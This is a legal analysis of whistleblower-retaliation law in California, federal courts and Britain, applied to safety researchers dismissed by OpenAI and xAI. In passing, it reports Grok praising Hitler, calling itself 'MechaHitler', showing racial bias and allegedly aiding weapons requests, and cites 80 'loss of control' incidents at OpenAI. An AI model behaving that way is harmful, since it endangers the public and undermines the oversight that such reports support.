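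They could instead argue that they had reported a breach of law. If OpenAI's published safety framework promised model monitoring that the new design made impossible, a warning about the design could also have been a report that OpenAI was violating SB 53. Without such a promise, the company could say the researchers merely disagreed with a technical choice. Wang faces the same difficulty if her main concern was the overall speed of AI development, which no statute limits.

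If Balesni's August proposal was a protected report, the 90-day presumption could help him, because the 90 days before his dismissal began on 3 July. The company would answer that the leak investigation explains the timing. It might also invoke section 1102.5's exclusion for trade secrets, which very likely include the design of an unreleased model. It would then have to show that one of the researchers had disclosed that design.

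### What evidence would decide between the accounts?

OpenAI's managers clearly knew about the researchers' safety views, so a court would focus mostly on motive. The best evidence would be the investigation file and the executives' messages about it. A message complaining about the proposal on model design, or about Korbak's requests to give METR more access, would greatly help the researchers. A record showing that investigators traced a particular secret to one of the researchers would help the company, at least against that person.

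OpenAI's rules on Signal would also matter. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the app, but that its use was not the sole reason for the dismissals. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If many OpenAI employees used them for work and kept their jobs, the rule would look like an excuse. Because the messages were deleted, OpenAI cannot easily prove what they contained, and the researchers would struggle to show that they were harmless.

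Several other employees attended meetings with the security team. A court would want to know whether any of them had broken the same rules, and whether they had also campaigned on safety. According to the researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for slower AI development. If OpenAI kept nearly all of them, signing the petition probably wasn't enough to get someone dismissed. The three dismissed researchers stood out for their close work with outside organisations, which equally supports the claim that they were dismissed for breaking rules and the claim that they were dismissed for campaigning on safety.

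OpenAI's explanation has been vague but fairly consistent. It said from the start that the three had mishandled sensitive information, and later added that there was more to the case. Wang has the best argument that the reason changed. She says OpenAI told her it dismissed her over her access to an executive's email, yet its spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. The spokeswoman may have meant that OpenAI objected to what Wang did with the access. If so, the company should be able to say what she did.

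Balesni's claim that OpenAI gave him written permission to speak to Greenblatt should be fairly easy to prove or disprove. If it is true, OpenAI's complaint about talking to outsiders looks much weaker. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that, according to the letter, the researchers also coordinated with board members and top executives about their outside contacts. Those board members and executives could be important witnesses.

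None of the three appears to have sued so far. In a letter on 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. The letter set a deadline of 13 November, and OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer. Unlike a lawsuit, a letter from members of Congress cannot force a company to hand over documents.

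In November California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called a loss of control in 80 incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he also criticised a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The lawsuit could reveal internal records of how the company handled warnings, even if it never addresses the dismissals.

OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR. This makes it less likely that the company wanted to use the dismissals as an excuse to cut METR off, as Balesni and Korbak feared. But it is weak evidence about why OpenAI dismissed them in October, because the company signed under heavy political pressure.

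### Ryan Beiermeister

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her because she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, and that her concerns had nothing to do with it. She denies discriminating against him.

Her alleged misconduct had no obvious connection with her safety work. A court could therefore examine the discrimination complaint largely on its own, asking who made it and when, whether OpenAI investigated it in the usual way, and how the company had treated other executives who faced similar complaints. Her case would be harder if the colleague complained before she objected to the launch. The timing would look suspicious if he complained afterwards and wanted the launch to go ahead, though in neither case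 would it settle whether she had discriminated against him.

Sayidali and colleagues write that almost nobody could prove that her dismissal was retaliation. That seems too pessimistic under California law. If she reasonably believed that the launch would break a law on child safety, section 1102.5 could protect her report, and she would need to show only that the report contributed to her dismissal. But OpenAI holds most of the evidence, and employers have a legal duty to deal with discrimination. Credible proof that OpenAI dismissed other executives for similar conduct would give it a strong defence that it would have dismissed her even without the report.

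### When the worker really did break a rule

Suppose OpenAI proves that one of the three October researchers broke its rules on sensitive information. The court would still have to consider under section 1102.6 whether a protected report also contributed to the dismissal. If it did, OpenAI would have to show that it would have dismissed the researcher for the breach alone. Showing that its policy allowed dismissal would not be enough, since many policies allow dismissal for breaches that managers usually punish with a warning.

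The company's reason for dismissing the employee must also be independent of her report. This would be difficult to show if the company objects that she discussed with outsiders the same danger she had reported to her manager. Disclosing a trade secret to them could be an independent reason, but the company's annoyance that she told them about the danger might not be. The company would have to persuade a jury that it dismissed her for disclosing the secret and would have done so even without that annoyance.

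Sometimes a company finds a breach only because it searched for one after the report. In the worked example, the vice president might read the evaluation lead's warning, order a search of her laptop and find that she once copied test data to a personal account. The breach is real, but nobody would have looked without her report. She would have a good argument that the report contributed to her dismissal, and the company would struggle to prove that it would have discovered the breach anyway. The company's position would be much stronger if it had found the breach while searching everyone's laptop after a leak.

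A company may also discover misconduct after it has dismissed the worker, often while preparing for trial. Misconduct that the company did not know about cannot have caused the dismissal. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), an age discrimination case, such evidence usually limits what the worker can recover without defeating her claim. Courts generally do not order a company to reinstate a worker it would have dismissed for the misconduct, and compensation for her lost pay usually covers only the period before the discovery.

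## When an executive's act counts as the company's act

A company that cannot deny that a safety report led to a dismissal may still try to blame the executive who made the decision. It might say that he ignored its whistleblower policy, defied the chief executive or was only protecting himself. In the United States, these arguments rarely save a company from paying ordinary damages, because only the company can dismiss an employee.

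### Why a dismissal belongs to the company

The argument for liability has three premises:

1. Only the company can end its employment contracts.
2. The company gives certain executives the power to end them on its behalf.
3. An executive who uses that power acts for the company, even when he misuses it.

The worker's contract is with the company, not the executive. The California Supreme Court relied on this point in *Miklosy v. Regents of the University of California* (2008). Two computer scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory said the laboratory had retaliated against them for reporting problems with a large laser project. They sued their supervisors and the university that ran the laboratory. The court rejected the wrongful discharge claim against the supervisors because only an employer can commit that tort, and a supervisor is merely "the agent by which an employer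 commits" it.

An executive's power to dismiss people usually comes with the job. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an executive has actual authority to do what he reasonably believes the company wants, based on what it has told him or let him do before. He has apparent authority if the company's own conduct leads others to reasonably believe that he has authority to act for it. If human resources routinely carries out a vice president's staffing decisions, he will normally have both kinds of authority.

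Suppose, however, that the company in the worked example reserves all dismissals to its chief executive, and the evaluation lead knows this. If the vice president alone tells her she is fired, she still has her job. But his act becomes the company's if the company ratifies it by showing, through words or conduct, that it accepts what he did. If senior managers learn the facts and then stop her pay and close her accounts, they have probably ratified the dismissal. To disown a dismissal, a company therefore has to reverse it.

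Companies are more likely to dispute the last premise, that an executive acts for the company even when he misuses his power. The leading authority against them is *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth* (1998), a U.S. Supreme Court case about sexual harassment. Kimberly Ellerth, a saleswoman, said that a manager, Ted Slowik, had repeatedly harassed her and threatened to damage her career. He never carried out the threats, and she was promoted. The Court had to decide when an employer is liable for what a supervisor does to a subordinate.

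In Burlington Industries v. Ellerth, the US Supreme Court distinguished harassment from "tangible employment actions", such as dismissing, demoting or refusing to promote someone. Any colleague can insult or injure an employee, but a supervisor can cut her pay or dismiss her only because the company gave him that power. The Court therefore called such a decision "an official act of the enterprise, a company act". Burlington could try to defend itself by pointing to its own good behaviour because Slowik, a supervisor, had not carried out his threats against Ellerth. It would have had no such defence if he had dismissed her for refusing his advances.

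*Ellerth* interpreted federal discrimination law, but its reasoning about dismissals applies equally to whistleblowers. The wording of the whistleblower statutes supports this. Section 1102.5 covers anyone acting on the employer's behalf, and Sarbanes-Oxley expressly bars retaliation by a listed company's officers, employees and agents.

The best reason to make shareholders pay for an executive who disobeyed the company's instructions is that the company chose him, gave him his power and can supervise him. The worker can do none of these things and usually cannot even see his instructions. If a written ban on retaliation were a complete defence, every company would have one, and workers would have little reason to rely on the statute. Shareholders can fairly object to paying for conduct the company prohibited. This objection is much stronger when a court wants to punish the company as well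 as compensate the worker, and the law gives it more weight in those cases.

Whether the company also had an unlawful motive is a separate question, which *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* addressed in the United States and *Royal Mail Group v Jhuti* in Britain.

### Top officers as the company's proxy

In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998), decided the same day as *Ellerth*, the Supreme Court considered the case of a lifeguard whose supervisors had harassed her. The Court noted that some officials are so senior that they are the organisation's "proxy", and gave the example of a company president in an earlier case. Lower courts have since treated owners, presidents and some other very senior officers as proxies, though a senior title alone may not be enough.

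The proxy rule matters for harassment that stops short of dismissal. An employer can normally defend itself by proving that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the worker unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedures. It loses this defence if the harasser was its proxy, because a proxy's harassment counts as the company's own act.

The "alter ego" rule adds very little in a dismissal case, because the company does not have the defence that the rule takes away. A worker seeking lost pay does not need to prove that the executive was the company's alter ego, though lawyers sometimes argue the point at length.

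### When the company disowns its executive

#### He broke company policy

An employee can act within the scope of employment while doing something the employer has forbidden, so a ban on retaliation does not make the vice president's decision a private act. The policy may help the worker if it required an independent review and the vice president skipped it.

Good policies can help a company defend itself against harassment claims, and genuine efforts to enforce them can protect it from punitive damages in federal discrimination cases. The company must still compensate a worker whom it has unlawfully dismissed.

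#### He disobeyed the chief executive

A chief executive can limit a vice president's power to dismiss employees or tell him how to use it. "You may not dismiss anyone without my signature" limits his power, and a worker who knows of the limit can treat an unsigned dismissal as having no effect. "Never dismiss anyone for raising a safety concern" leaves him the power but tells him when not to use it. If he disobeys that instruction, the company can discipline him, but it has still dismissed the worker.

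A chief executive who discovers the disobedience can offer to reinstate the dismissed employee with back pay. That would limit her losses and make it easier to believe that the company disapproved of the dismissal. The company's disapproval would be harder to believe if the chief executive learned why she was dismissed and let the decision stand.

#### He acted for private ends

Companies sometimes escape vicarious liability because an employee was pursuing his own business. xAI faced this problem when it sued its rival OpenAI over former xAI employees who had allegedly taken trade secrets. Mondaq's *xai v openai motion to dismiss granted* reports that the court rejected xAI's theory of vicarious liability and its claim that OpenAI had induced the thefts. Somebody negotiating for a new job can download his old employer's files without any power from the new employer, but an executive needs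 power from the company to dismiss a subordinate.

Even when an executive has bad motives, a dismissal usually also serves some purpose of the company. If a vice president dismisses an evaluation lead because a delayed release would cost him his bonus, he is also trying to get the company's product out on time. These mixed motives keep him within the scope of his employment.

A company is normally treated as knowing what an executive knows about his work. Under the adverse-interest exception in the *Restatement*, it is not treated as knowing this if the executive acts against the company's interests, intending to serve only himself or somebody else. New York's highest court held in *Kirschner v. KPMG* (2010) that the exception applies only if the executive has "totally abandoned" the company's interests, which few executives do.

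Even when an executive acts entirely against the company's interests, the company may be unable to use the adverse-interest exception against an innocent outsider. The founder of ChinaCast, an education company, moved about $120 million of its money to accounts he and his allies controlled, while assuring investors that its finances were sound. In *In re ChinaCast Education Corp. Securities Litigation* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that his knowledge still counted as the company's, because the investors had relied in good faith on what he said as its chief executive.

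The hardest case for a whistleblower would be one in which an executive takes bribes from a testing firm to approve false results, then dismisses the evaluator who reports him. Because he was harming the company for his own profit, the company could argue that he was not acting on its behalf. It could also argue that it never knew of her report. She would probably still win her lost pay, because he used the company's power to dismiss her and she had dealt honestly with the company. *Ellerth* supports her claim, since a supervisor who dismisses a woman for rejecting his advances is not serving a business purpose either. But the result is not certain under every whistleblower statute.

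The exception is more useful in other disputes. If the company later sues the executive for the bribes, the exception prevents him from arguing that the company knew about them because he did. It can also matter in criminal law, where American federal courts generally convict a company of an employee's crime only if the employee meant, at least in part, to benefit the company.

### Crimes and retaliation in Britain

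British criminal law traditionally made it much harder to convict a company. In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass* (1972), a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the cheaper packs and charged a customer the full price. The manager had failed to check the shelves. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care and the offence was the fault of "another person". The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the manager was another person, because only the board, the managing director and perhaps a few other top officers were the company's "directing mind and will".

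The rule favours large companies. Tesco, with hundreds of shops, could blame a shop's manager for neglecting the shelves, but a shopkeeper who owned one shop would have been personally at fault for the same neglect. An AI company with several layers of vice presidents would benefit in the same way.

The Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from New Zealand, broadened the test in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995). Meridian's chief investment officer and another investment manager had secretly used funds under its control to buy a large stake in a listed company. New Zealand law required an investor to disclose such a stake as soon as it knew it had one, but Meridian's board did not know about the purchase. Lord Hoffmann said that a court should look at the law in question and decide whose act or knowledge that law was meant to treat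 as the company's. A disclosure law would achieve little if only the board's knowledge counted as the company's, so the chief investment officer's knowledge counted as Meridian's even though he had acted for a corrupt purpose.

Parliament has since gone further for particular crimes. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a company's liability depends partly on how its senior management organised its activities. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 makes a company guilty of fraud and many other economic crimes if a senior manager commits them within the actual or apparent scope of his authority. A senior manager is someone with a significant role in running the whole business or a substantial part of it. A vice president in charge of model releases could well qualify. The government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill in 2025 to extend this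 test to all crimes.

None of these tests decides whether a dismissed whistleblower receives compensation. An employee who claims automatically unfair dismissal under section 103A of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* sues her employer for its own act, so it does not matter whether the manager who dismissed her was the company's directing mind. Nor can the company defend itself by showing that it took reasonable steps to prevent the dismissal. The directing-mind test would matter only if managers had also committed a crime such as fraud, because retaliation against a whistleblower is not in itself a crime in Britain.

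The "all reasonable steps" defence applies to claims about mistreatment by colleagues. In *NHS Manchester v Fecitt* (2011), nurses had reported that a colleague was exaggerating his qualifications, and other staff became hostile to them. The Court of Appeal held that the employer was not vicariously liable, because the hostile colleagues had not broken any law. Parliament responded in 2013 by amending section 47B. An employer is now liable when one worker retaliates against another in the course of employment, even if it did not know about or approve of the retaliation, unless it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent it.

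The defence is difficult to establish because the employer must have taken "all" reasonable steps. A similar defence failed in *Allay (UK) Ltd v Gehlen* (2021), a racial harassment case, because the employer's staff training had gone stale and managers had failed to act on racist remarks. An AI company would need more than annual whistleblowing training, particularly if its leaders knew that an executive was hostile to the safety team.

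The division between dismissal and mistreatment is less clear than the statute suggests. In *Timis v Osipov* (2018), the Court of Appeal let a dismissed chief executive sue two directors under section 47B for their part in his dismissal. In *Rice v Wicked Vision* (2025), it followed that ruling and accepted that an employer could be vicariously liable on the same basis. A dismissed worker may therefore be able to use section 47B's easier test of causation against the company, though the company could then try to prove that it took all reasonable steps.

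### Devin Kim's dismissal from xAI

Devin Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court on 9 June 2026. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, 2026) alleges that an executive defied his chief executive on safety and then dismissed an employee who wouldn't drop the subject.

Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees, and at first reported directly to Musk. In December 2024 the company promoted him to lead its research tools, and he began reporting to Jimmy Ba, a co-founder. Kim says he warned Ba and others that the company gave safety too few resources, and that its chatbot, Grok, could help people make bombs or biological weapons. Ba allegedly once replied that "AI safety is useless".

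In June 2025 Kim began studying Grok's political and racial bias with Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser. The next month Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on X, Musk's social media platform. Kim then moved to the safety team full-time. He says he found that the latest model systematically discriminated against some racial groups, and in August he sent a report to the legal department. Ba received a copy.

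On Friday 12 September, Kim updated Musk on the project. Musk allegedly told him that Ba had been unable to name any rubric that xAI used to evaluate its models. Kim and Hendrycks were planning to demonstrate their work the following week, but on Monday evening Ba took Kim to an interview room, said the project was "not working out" and dismissed him. Kim called Hendrycks, who objected that the dismissal had no basis. Someone from human resources then took Kim's laptop and escorted him out. Kim messaged Musk that night to ask for his job back, and says Musk never replied.

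Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that neither xAI nor SpaceX immediately responded to requests for comment. Neither company appears to have answered the allegations publicly since, and no court appears to have ruled on them.

Kim still has to prove that the law protected his reports. SB 53's whistleblower rules took effect more than three months after his dismissal, so he relies mainly on sections 1102.5 and 98.6 and on the public-policy tort. He spoke to the right people, including Musk and the head of legal, but the laws he cites vary in how well they support his claim. The California provision on AI bias that he quotes describes what "should" happen, which sounds more like a principle than a duty. The federal weapons law he cites requires knowledge that the recipient intends a violent crime. His stronger argument may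 be that xAI misled consumers by presenting Grok as safe and unbiased, if he can show that his reports gave him reasonable cause to believe it.

### Does Ba's defiance of Musk matter?

Kim says that Musk expected the company to follow the law and test its models properly, and that Ba ignored these directions. Kim alleges that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid testing that EU law required, and that Musk had to intervene.

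If that is true, it does not release xAI from liability for ordinary damages. Musk's alleged instructions concerned safety and obeying the law, and nothing in Kim's account suggests that Ba lacked the power to dismiss him. Ba was his supervisor, human resources helped carry out the decision, and the company cut off his access. xAI's liability for these damages does not depend on whether a co-founder like Ba was also its proxy.

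The adverse-interest exception would not help xAI much either. Ba allegedly wanted xAI to be the first company to build a superintelligence, regardless of the consequences. That ambition may have been reckless, but it was for the company. Kim also alleges that xAI dismissed him partly to stop his equity from vesting, which would have saved the company money with no obvious benefit to Ba.

The conflict with Musk gives Kim a stronger argument about motive. Kim had just briefed the chief executive on work that Ba opposed, and the chief executive had allegedly questioned Ba's competence. Ba dismissed Kim one working day later. The 90-day presumption in section 98.6 could help Kim if what he reported was protected.

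xAI could also use these facts in its defense. It could say that a company whose chief executive welcomed safety work had no reason to punish it, and that the two men could not work together. It could also say that complaining about a manager who disobeys Musk is not the same as reporting a breach of the law. Kim's account of Musk is not entirely consistent, because he also says that Musk wanted the models to reject anything "woke" and that clumsy instructions meant to correct such a bias produced the MechaHitler episode. xAI's lawyers could use this to argue that the dispute was about what an unbiased chatbot should say.

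xAI would gain most from blaming Ba when the court considers punitive damages, for which the rank and involvement of the people responsible matter under California's rules on managing agents. But it would be awkward to argue that Ba was a rogue who ignored instructions and also that he had sound business reasons for dismissing Kim. A company may put forward both defences, though a jury may not find them convincing together. Ba might not cooperate with the first one. He left xAI in February 2026 and returned to the University of Toronto, according to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*.

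Musk's silence after Kim's message is weaker evidence of ratification than it may seem, because ratification requires knowledge of the important facts, and Kim does not say he told Musk why he thought Ba had dismissed him. Musk may not even have read the message. Hendrycks could be a more valuable witness because, according to Kim, he says Ba kept changing his explanation. But xAI would probably question Hendrycks's independence, since he co-founded the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that named Kim its president shortly before Kim sued.

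### Can SpaceX be liable for a dismissal at xAI?

Ba dismissed Kim in September 2025, five months before SpaceX bought xAI. Kim's lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, plead that SpaceX has since taken on xAI's "assets and liabilities", but they describe the dismissal as xAI's act in every claim in the lawsuit.

A parent company is not normally liable for what its subsidiary does. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the federal government wanted a parent company to help pay to clean up pollution at a subsidiary's chemical plant in Michigan. The Supreme Court held that the parent could be liable for the subsidiary's acts if the two companies had misused the corporate form so badly that a court should ignore the separation between them, which lawyers call piercing the veil. The parent could also be liable for its own acts if it had itself run the plant's operations involving pollution.

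The Court added that people who hold positions in both companies are presumably acting for the subsidiary when they do the subsidiary's business. Musk led both SpaceX and xAI in September 2025. Even if he had approved Kim's dismissal, a court would presumably treat him as acting for xAI. Nothing in Kim's account suggests that anyone acting for SpaceX took part.

Employment law has a somewhat broader test, the integrated-enterprise test, which lets courts treat two companies as a single employer. A California appeals court used it in *Laird v. Capital Cities/ABC* (1998). Courts look at whether the companies share operations, management and ownership or financial control, and above all at whether one controls employment decisions at the other. Musk's role in both companies helps Kim a little, but Kim says that xAI hired him, set his pay and controlled his work, which is evidence against treating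 SpaceX as his employer.

His remaining route is successor liability. Under *Ray v. Alad Corp.* (1977), a company that buys another's assets in California generally takes on its liabilities only if it agrees to, the two companies merge, the buyer is a mere continuation of the seller, or the sale was a fraud meant to escape creditors. (The court added a further exception for some claims about defective products.)

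The February deal does not fit any of these easily. SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) merged xAI's holding company into X.AI Holdings LLC, a new SpaceX subsidiary, rather than into SpaceX itself. Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026) explains that this common structure keeps xAI's debts and legal liabilities separate from its parent's. A corporate lawyer told Reuters that a target's earlier liabilities do not necessarily become the parent's in such a deal. Kim's statement that SpaceX took on xAI's liabilities therefore looks doubtful if it rests on the February merger alone.

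Later events may have improved Kim's case. On 6 May 2026, a month before Kim sued, Musk wrote that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company", according to Bernama's *Musk Says XAI To No Longer Operate As Separate Company* (2026). After xAI renamed its X account SpaceXAI in early July, dev.ua's *Elon Musk liquidated xAI and created SpaceXAI* reported that the company no longer existed as a legal entity. But on 4 August, when SpaceX published its first quarterly report, Swift's *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (2026) still described xAI as a subsidiary. A new brand name does not dissolve a company, so Kim would need the corporate records to prove what happened.

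If SpaceX has merged Kim's former employer, X.AI Corp., into itself, it will normally have taken on the company's liabilities, including any owed to him. If it has moved the staff and assets to SpaceX and left an empty company behind, he could argue that SpaceX is liable because it is merely continuing xAI's business. If X.AI Corp. still exists and can pay, he may not need SpaceX to recover his lost wages. Having SpaceX as a defendant would matter more for punitive damages, which he wants the court to base on the defendants' ability to pay.

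## Who made the final decision, and whose motive counts

A dismissal can be the company's act even if the person who signed it had never heard of the worker's safety report. To count as retaliation, though, it must have happened because of the report, which depends on the motives of the people involved. When several people contributed to the decision, the company will usually argue that only the signatory's motive counts, while the worker will argue that the executive she criticised actually made the decision.

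### Three meanings of final authority

"Final decision-making authority" can mean at least three things, and lawyers sometimes slide from one to another.

The narrowest kind of authority is the formal power to dismiss, which makes the chief executive the final decision-maker in the worked example. But if the chief executive signs every dismissal that the vice president proposes, the vice president has actual control of the outcome. The power to set policy is authority over the rules that everyone else must follow, such as when managers may dismiss staff or which tests a model must pass before release. An executive who dismisses people every month may have no say over those rules.

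The U.S. Supreme Court has acknowledged that the person with formal power to make a decision may not be the one who actually controls it. In *Vance v. Ball State University* (2013), a harassment case, it defined a supervisor as someone with the power to make decisions such as dismissal. It added that if an employer reserves those decisions for a few people who have to rely on recommendations from others, it may have effectively delegated the power to the people who make the recommendations.

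A whistleblower at a private company does not have to show that anyone involved in her dismissal set policy, at least to recover ordinary damages. That requirement comes from lawsuits against cities.

### Why cities are different

Section 1983 of title 42 of the U.S. Code, which dates from 1871, lets people sue over violations of their constitutional rights by those acting under state authority. In *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), women who worked for New York City challenged a rule that forced pregnant employees to take unpaid leave before they had any medical need for it. The Supreme Court held that they could sue the city, but that a city is liable under section 1983 only if its own policy or custom caused the violation, and is not vicariously liable. The Court relied on the statute's wording and history, since Congress in 1871 had rejected a proposal to make local governments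 pay for damage by rioters.

Officials often violate people's rights without a written rule that requires it, so the courts had to decide when one person's decision amounts to policy. In *Pembaur v. City of Cincinnati* (1986), deputies wanted to detain two witnesses at a doctor's clinic, but the doctor would not let them in. The county prosecutor told them to go in anyway, and officers chopped down the door. The Court held that this single order could make the county liable, because the prosecutor had final authority over the matter. Justice Brennan added that a sheriff might have the power to hire and fire staff but not to set the county's employment policy. If so, the county would not be liable under section 1983 for the sheriff's unlawful dismissals.

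In *City of St. Louis v. Praprotnik* (1988), James Praprotnik, a city architect, said that his superiors had transferred him and later laid him off because he had appealed against a suspension. The Supreme Court overturned the jury's verdict against the city. Justice O'Connor, writing for four justices, said that state law determines which officials set final policy. A manager who must follow someone else's policy does not become a policymaker just because nobody reviewed a decision. The city would be responsible, however, if its policymakers approved both the decision "and the basis for it".

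An engineer who tests AI software for a city's police department could lose a section 1983 claim against the city even if her department head plainly retaliated against her. To win, she would have to trace the dismissal to someone who set the city's employment policy, perhaps the council or a civil service commission.

An engineer at a private company does not face this difficulty. The Court derived the rule from section 1983, but under the whistleblower statutes for private employers, the company answers for its officers and other agents. Many federal courts apply *Monell* to private companies that perform government functions, such as running a prison, but only when somebody sues them under section 1983. An AI company that defends a whistleblower claim by saying its vice president was "not a final policymaker" is using the wrong test for liability. The argument is stronger against punitive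 damages, where California law uses a similar idea.

### *Staub* and the innocent signatory

The cat's paw theory takes its name from an old fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling roasting chestnuts out of a fire. The cat burns its paws and the monkey takes the chestnuts. Judge Richard Posner brought the story into American employment law in 1990. In the legal theory, the monkey is the biased manager and the cat is the unsuspecting person who signs the dismissal.

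The leading case is *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), in which the US Supreme Court considered the dismissal of Vincent Staub, a hospital technician and army reservist. His supervisor, Janice Mulally, resented the time he spent on military duty and asked a colleague to help "get rid of him". Her boss, Michael Korenchuk, called Staub's service a waste of taxpayers' money.

In January 2004, Mulally gave Staub a disciplinary warning for leaving his work area. Staub says the rule she cited did not exist and that, even if it had, he would not have broken it. The warning told him to report to Mulally or Korenchuk whenever he had no patients. In April, Korenchuk told Linda Buck, the vice president of human resources, that Staub had left his desk without telling a supervisor. Staub says he had left Korenchuk a voicemail. Buck reviewed his personnel file and dismissed him. When he complained that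 Mulally had made up the basis for the warning, Buck did not ask Mulally about it and stood by her decision.

Staub never claimed that Buck was hostile to the army, but a jury found for Staub and awarded him $57,640. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the verdict because Buck had looked at the file and spoken to another colleague. In its view, a cat's paw claim could succeed only if the decision-maker had relied blindly on the biased supervisor.

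The Supreme Court rejected that test. Justice Scalia wrote that an employer is liable under the statute protecting military service if three conditions hold:

- a supervisor does something out of hostility to the employee's service;
- the supervisor intends it to lead to a dismissal or another adverse action;
- it is a proximate cause of that action, meaning that the connection is not too remote or accidental.

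The intent requirement was a partial defeat for Staub, who had argued that any biased entry in his file was enough if it later contributed to his dismissal. The statute requires bias to be a "motivating factor" in the employer's action, and Scalia thought it was hard to call bias a motivating factor when the writer of the biased report had not wanted anyone dismissed.

The hospital also wanted a rule that an independent investigation always protects the employer, but the US Supreme Court refused. An employer is not liable if its investigation leads to a dismissal for reasons unrelated to the supervisor's biased act, which the employer must prove under this statute. The biased report may still be a cause of the dismissal if the investigator takes it into account without establishing that the dismissal was otherwise justified.

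The Court did not decide whether an employer is liable when the biased accusation comes from a colleague without supervisory power. At an AI company, such an accusation could easily come from a researcher on the release team who has no authority over the evaluation lead. The Court also left open whether an employer has a defence if the employee never used its grievance process, and whether it is liable when a supervisor intends one punishment and causes another.

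*Staub* interpreted a statute on military service, so it does not settle what every whistleblower law means. Its reasoning may help whistleblowers who need to prove only a contributing factor, because Scalia accepted that bias behind a report might be a "factor" in a dismissal even if nobody intended the dismissal. A worker suing under Sarbanes-Oxley could argue that her statute requires only such a factor, though she would still have to show that the company treated her worse because of what she reported.

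### California's test of independence

Seven years earlier, a California appeals court had reached a similar result in *Reeves v. Safeway* (2004). William Reeves, a clerk at the supermarket chain since 1969, had complained several times to his store manager, Fred Demarest, that male employees were sexually harassing female colleagues. Demarest seemed to resent the complaints and told Reeves that the problem existed "between your ears" unless the women came forward themselves.

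One night in May 1998, Reeves returned to the store just after closing because he urgently needed the toilet. He argued with the employee at the door, who said he had pushed her. He denies touching her. Demarest spoke to witnesses but not to Reeves, then called the company's security department. A security officer interviewed Reeves and recommended dismissing him. The district manager, Moira Hollis, agreed during a 15-to-20-minute phone call. She had not looked at Reeves's personnel file, did not know his side of the story and had never heard about his harassment complaints.

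Safeway argued that Hollis could not have retaliated for complaints she knew nothing about. The California Court of Appeal called this the "defense of ignorance". It accepted that people cannot retaliate for something they have never heard of, but held that one manager's ignorance is not the same as the company's. Safeway could be liable if Demarest's retaliatory motive was a but-for cause of the dismissal, a question the court left to a jury.

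The court explained in a footnote that an intermediary breaks the causal chain only by taking "truly independent action", so the number of people who reviewed the dismissal matters little. Harrison (the security officer) and Hollis both stood between Demarest and Reeves, but Demarest had chosen the department, described the incident as possible workplace violence and passed on his witnesses' accounts.

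California judges can now instruct jurors that a company may be liable if an unaware decision-maker followed a recommendation from somebody with retaliatory intent, or relied on facts that person provided (Judicial Council of California, *CACI No. 2511. Adverse Action Made by Decision Maker Without Animus*, 2025). *Reeves* and this instruction concern California's discrimination statute, but the same approach should work at least as well under section 1102.5, because a whistleblower there has to prove only that her report contributed to her dismissal.

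She does need evidence that the hostile manager influenced the outcome. A former human resources executive at Countrywide, a mortgage lender, won a $3 million verdict but lost it on appeal. ELInfoNet's *Alleged protected activity unrelated to discharge, California court finds* reports that he had no proof that the decision-maker knew of his protected activity or that his former supervisor had affected the decision. The appeals court did not publish that ruling, so it is not a precedent. The link was much clearer in a claim against Kindred Hospital, which the California Court of Appeal (2014) let go forward. A supervisor displeased with an employee's earlier testimony had played a substantial role in investigating him, and so could portray him in the worst possible light.

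### *Jhuti* and the invented reason

British tribunals used to look almost entirely at the person who made the decision to dismiss. That changed with the case of Ms Jhuti, who had just started work at Royal Mail. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Invented or hidden what was the real reason for dismissal*, she suspected that a colleague was breaking company policy and the communications regulator's guidance by offering customers tailor-made incentives. The resulting sales helped him earn a bonus and indirectly benefited her manager, Mr Widmer.

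When Jhuti reported her concerns, her manager bullied her and built a false record of poor performance. Royal Mail then asked someone else to decide whether to dismiss her. Jhuti was on sick leave with stress, anxiety and depression and could not present her case. The decision-maker believed the record and dismissed her in good faith.

The Court of Appeal ruled against Jhuti because the decision-maker had not acted on her disclosures. Freshfields' *Whistleblowing spotlight is on the decision maker's reason for dismissal* notes that the court left open whether the result might differ if, for example, a chief executive had manipulated the decision. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the ruling. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Royal Mail Group Ltd v Jhuti* (2019), it reasoned that Parliament intended section 103A to make a dismissal automatically unfair when whistleblowing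 was the real reason for it. The court therefore held that if someone above the employee decides she should go because of her disclosure, and hides this behind an invented reason that the decision-maker adopts, the hidden reason is the reason for the dismissal.

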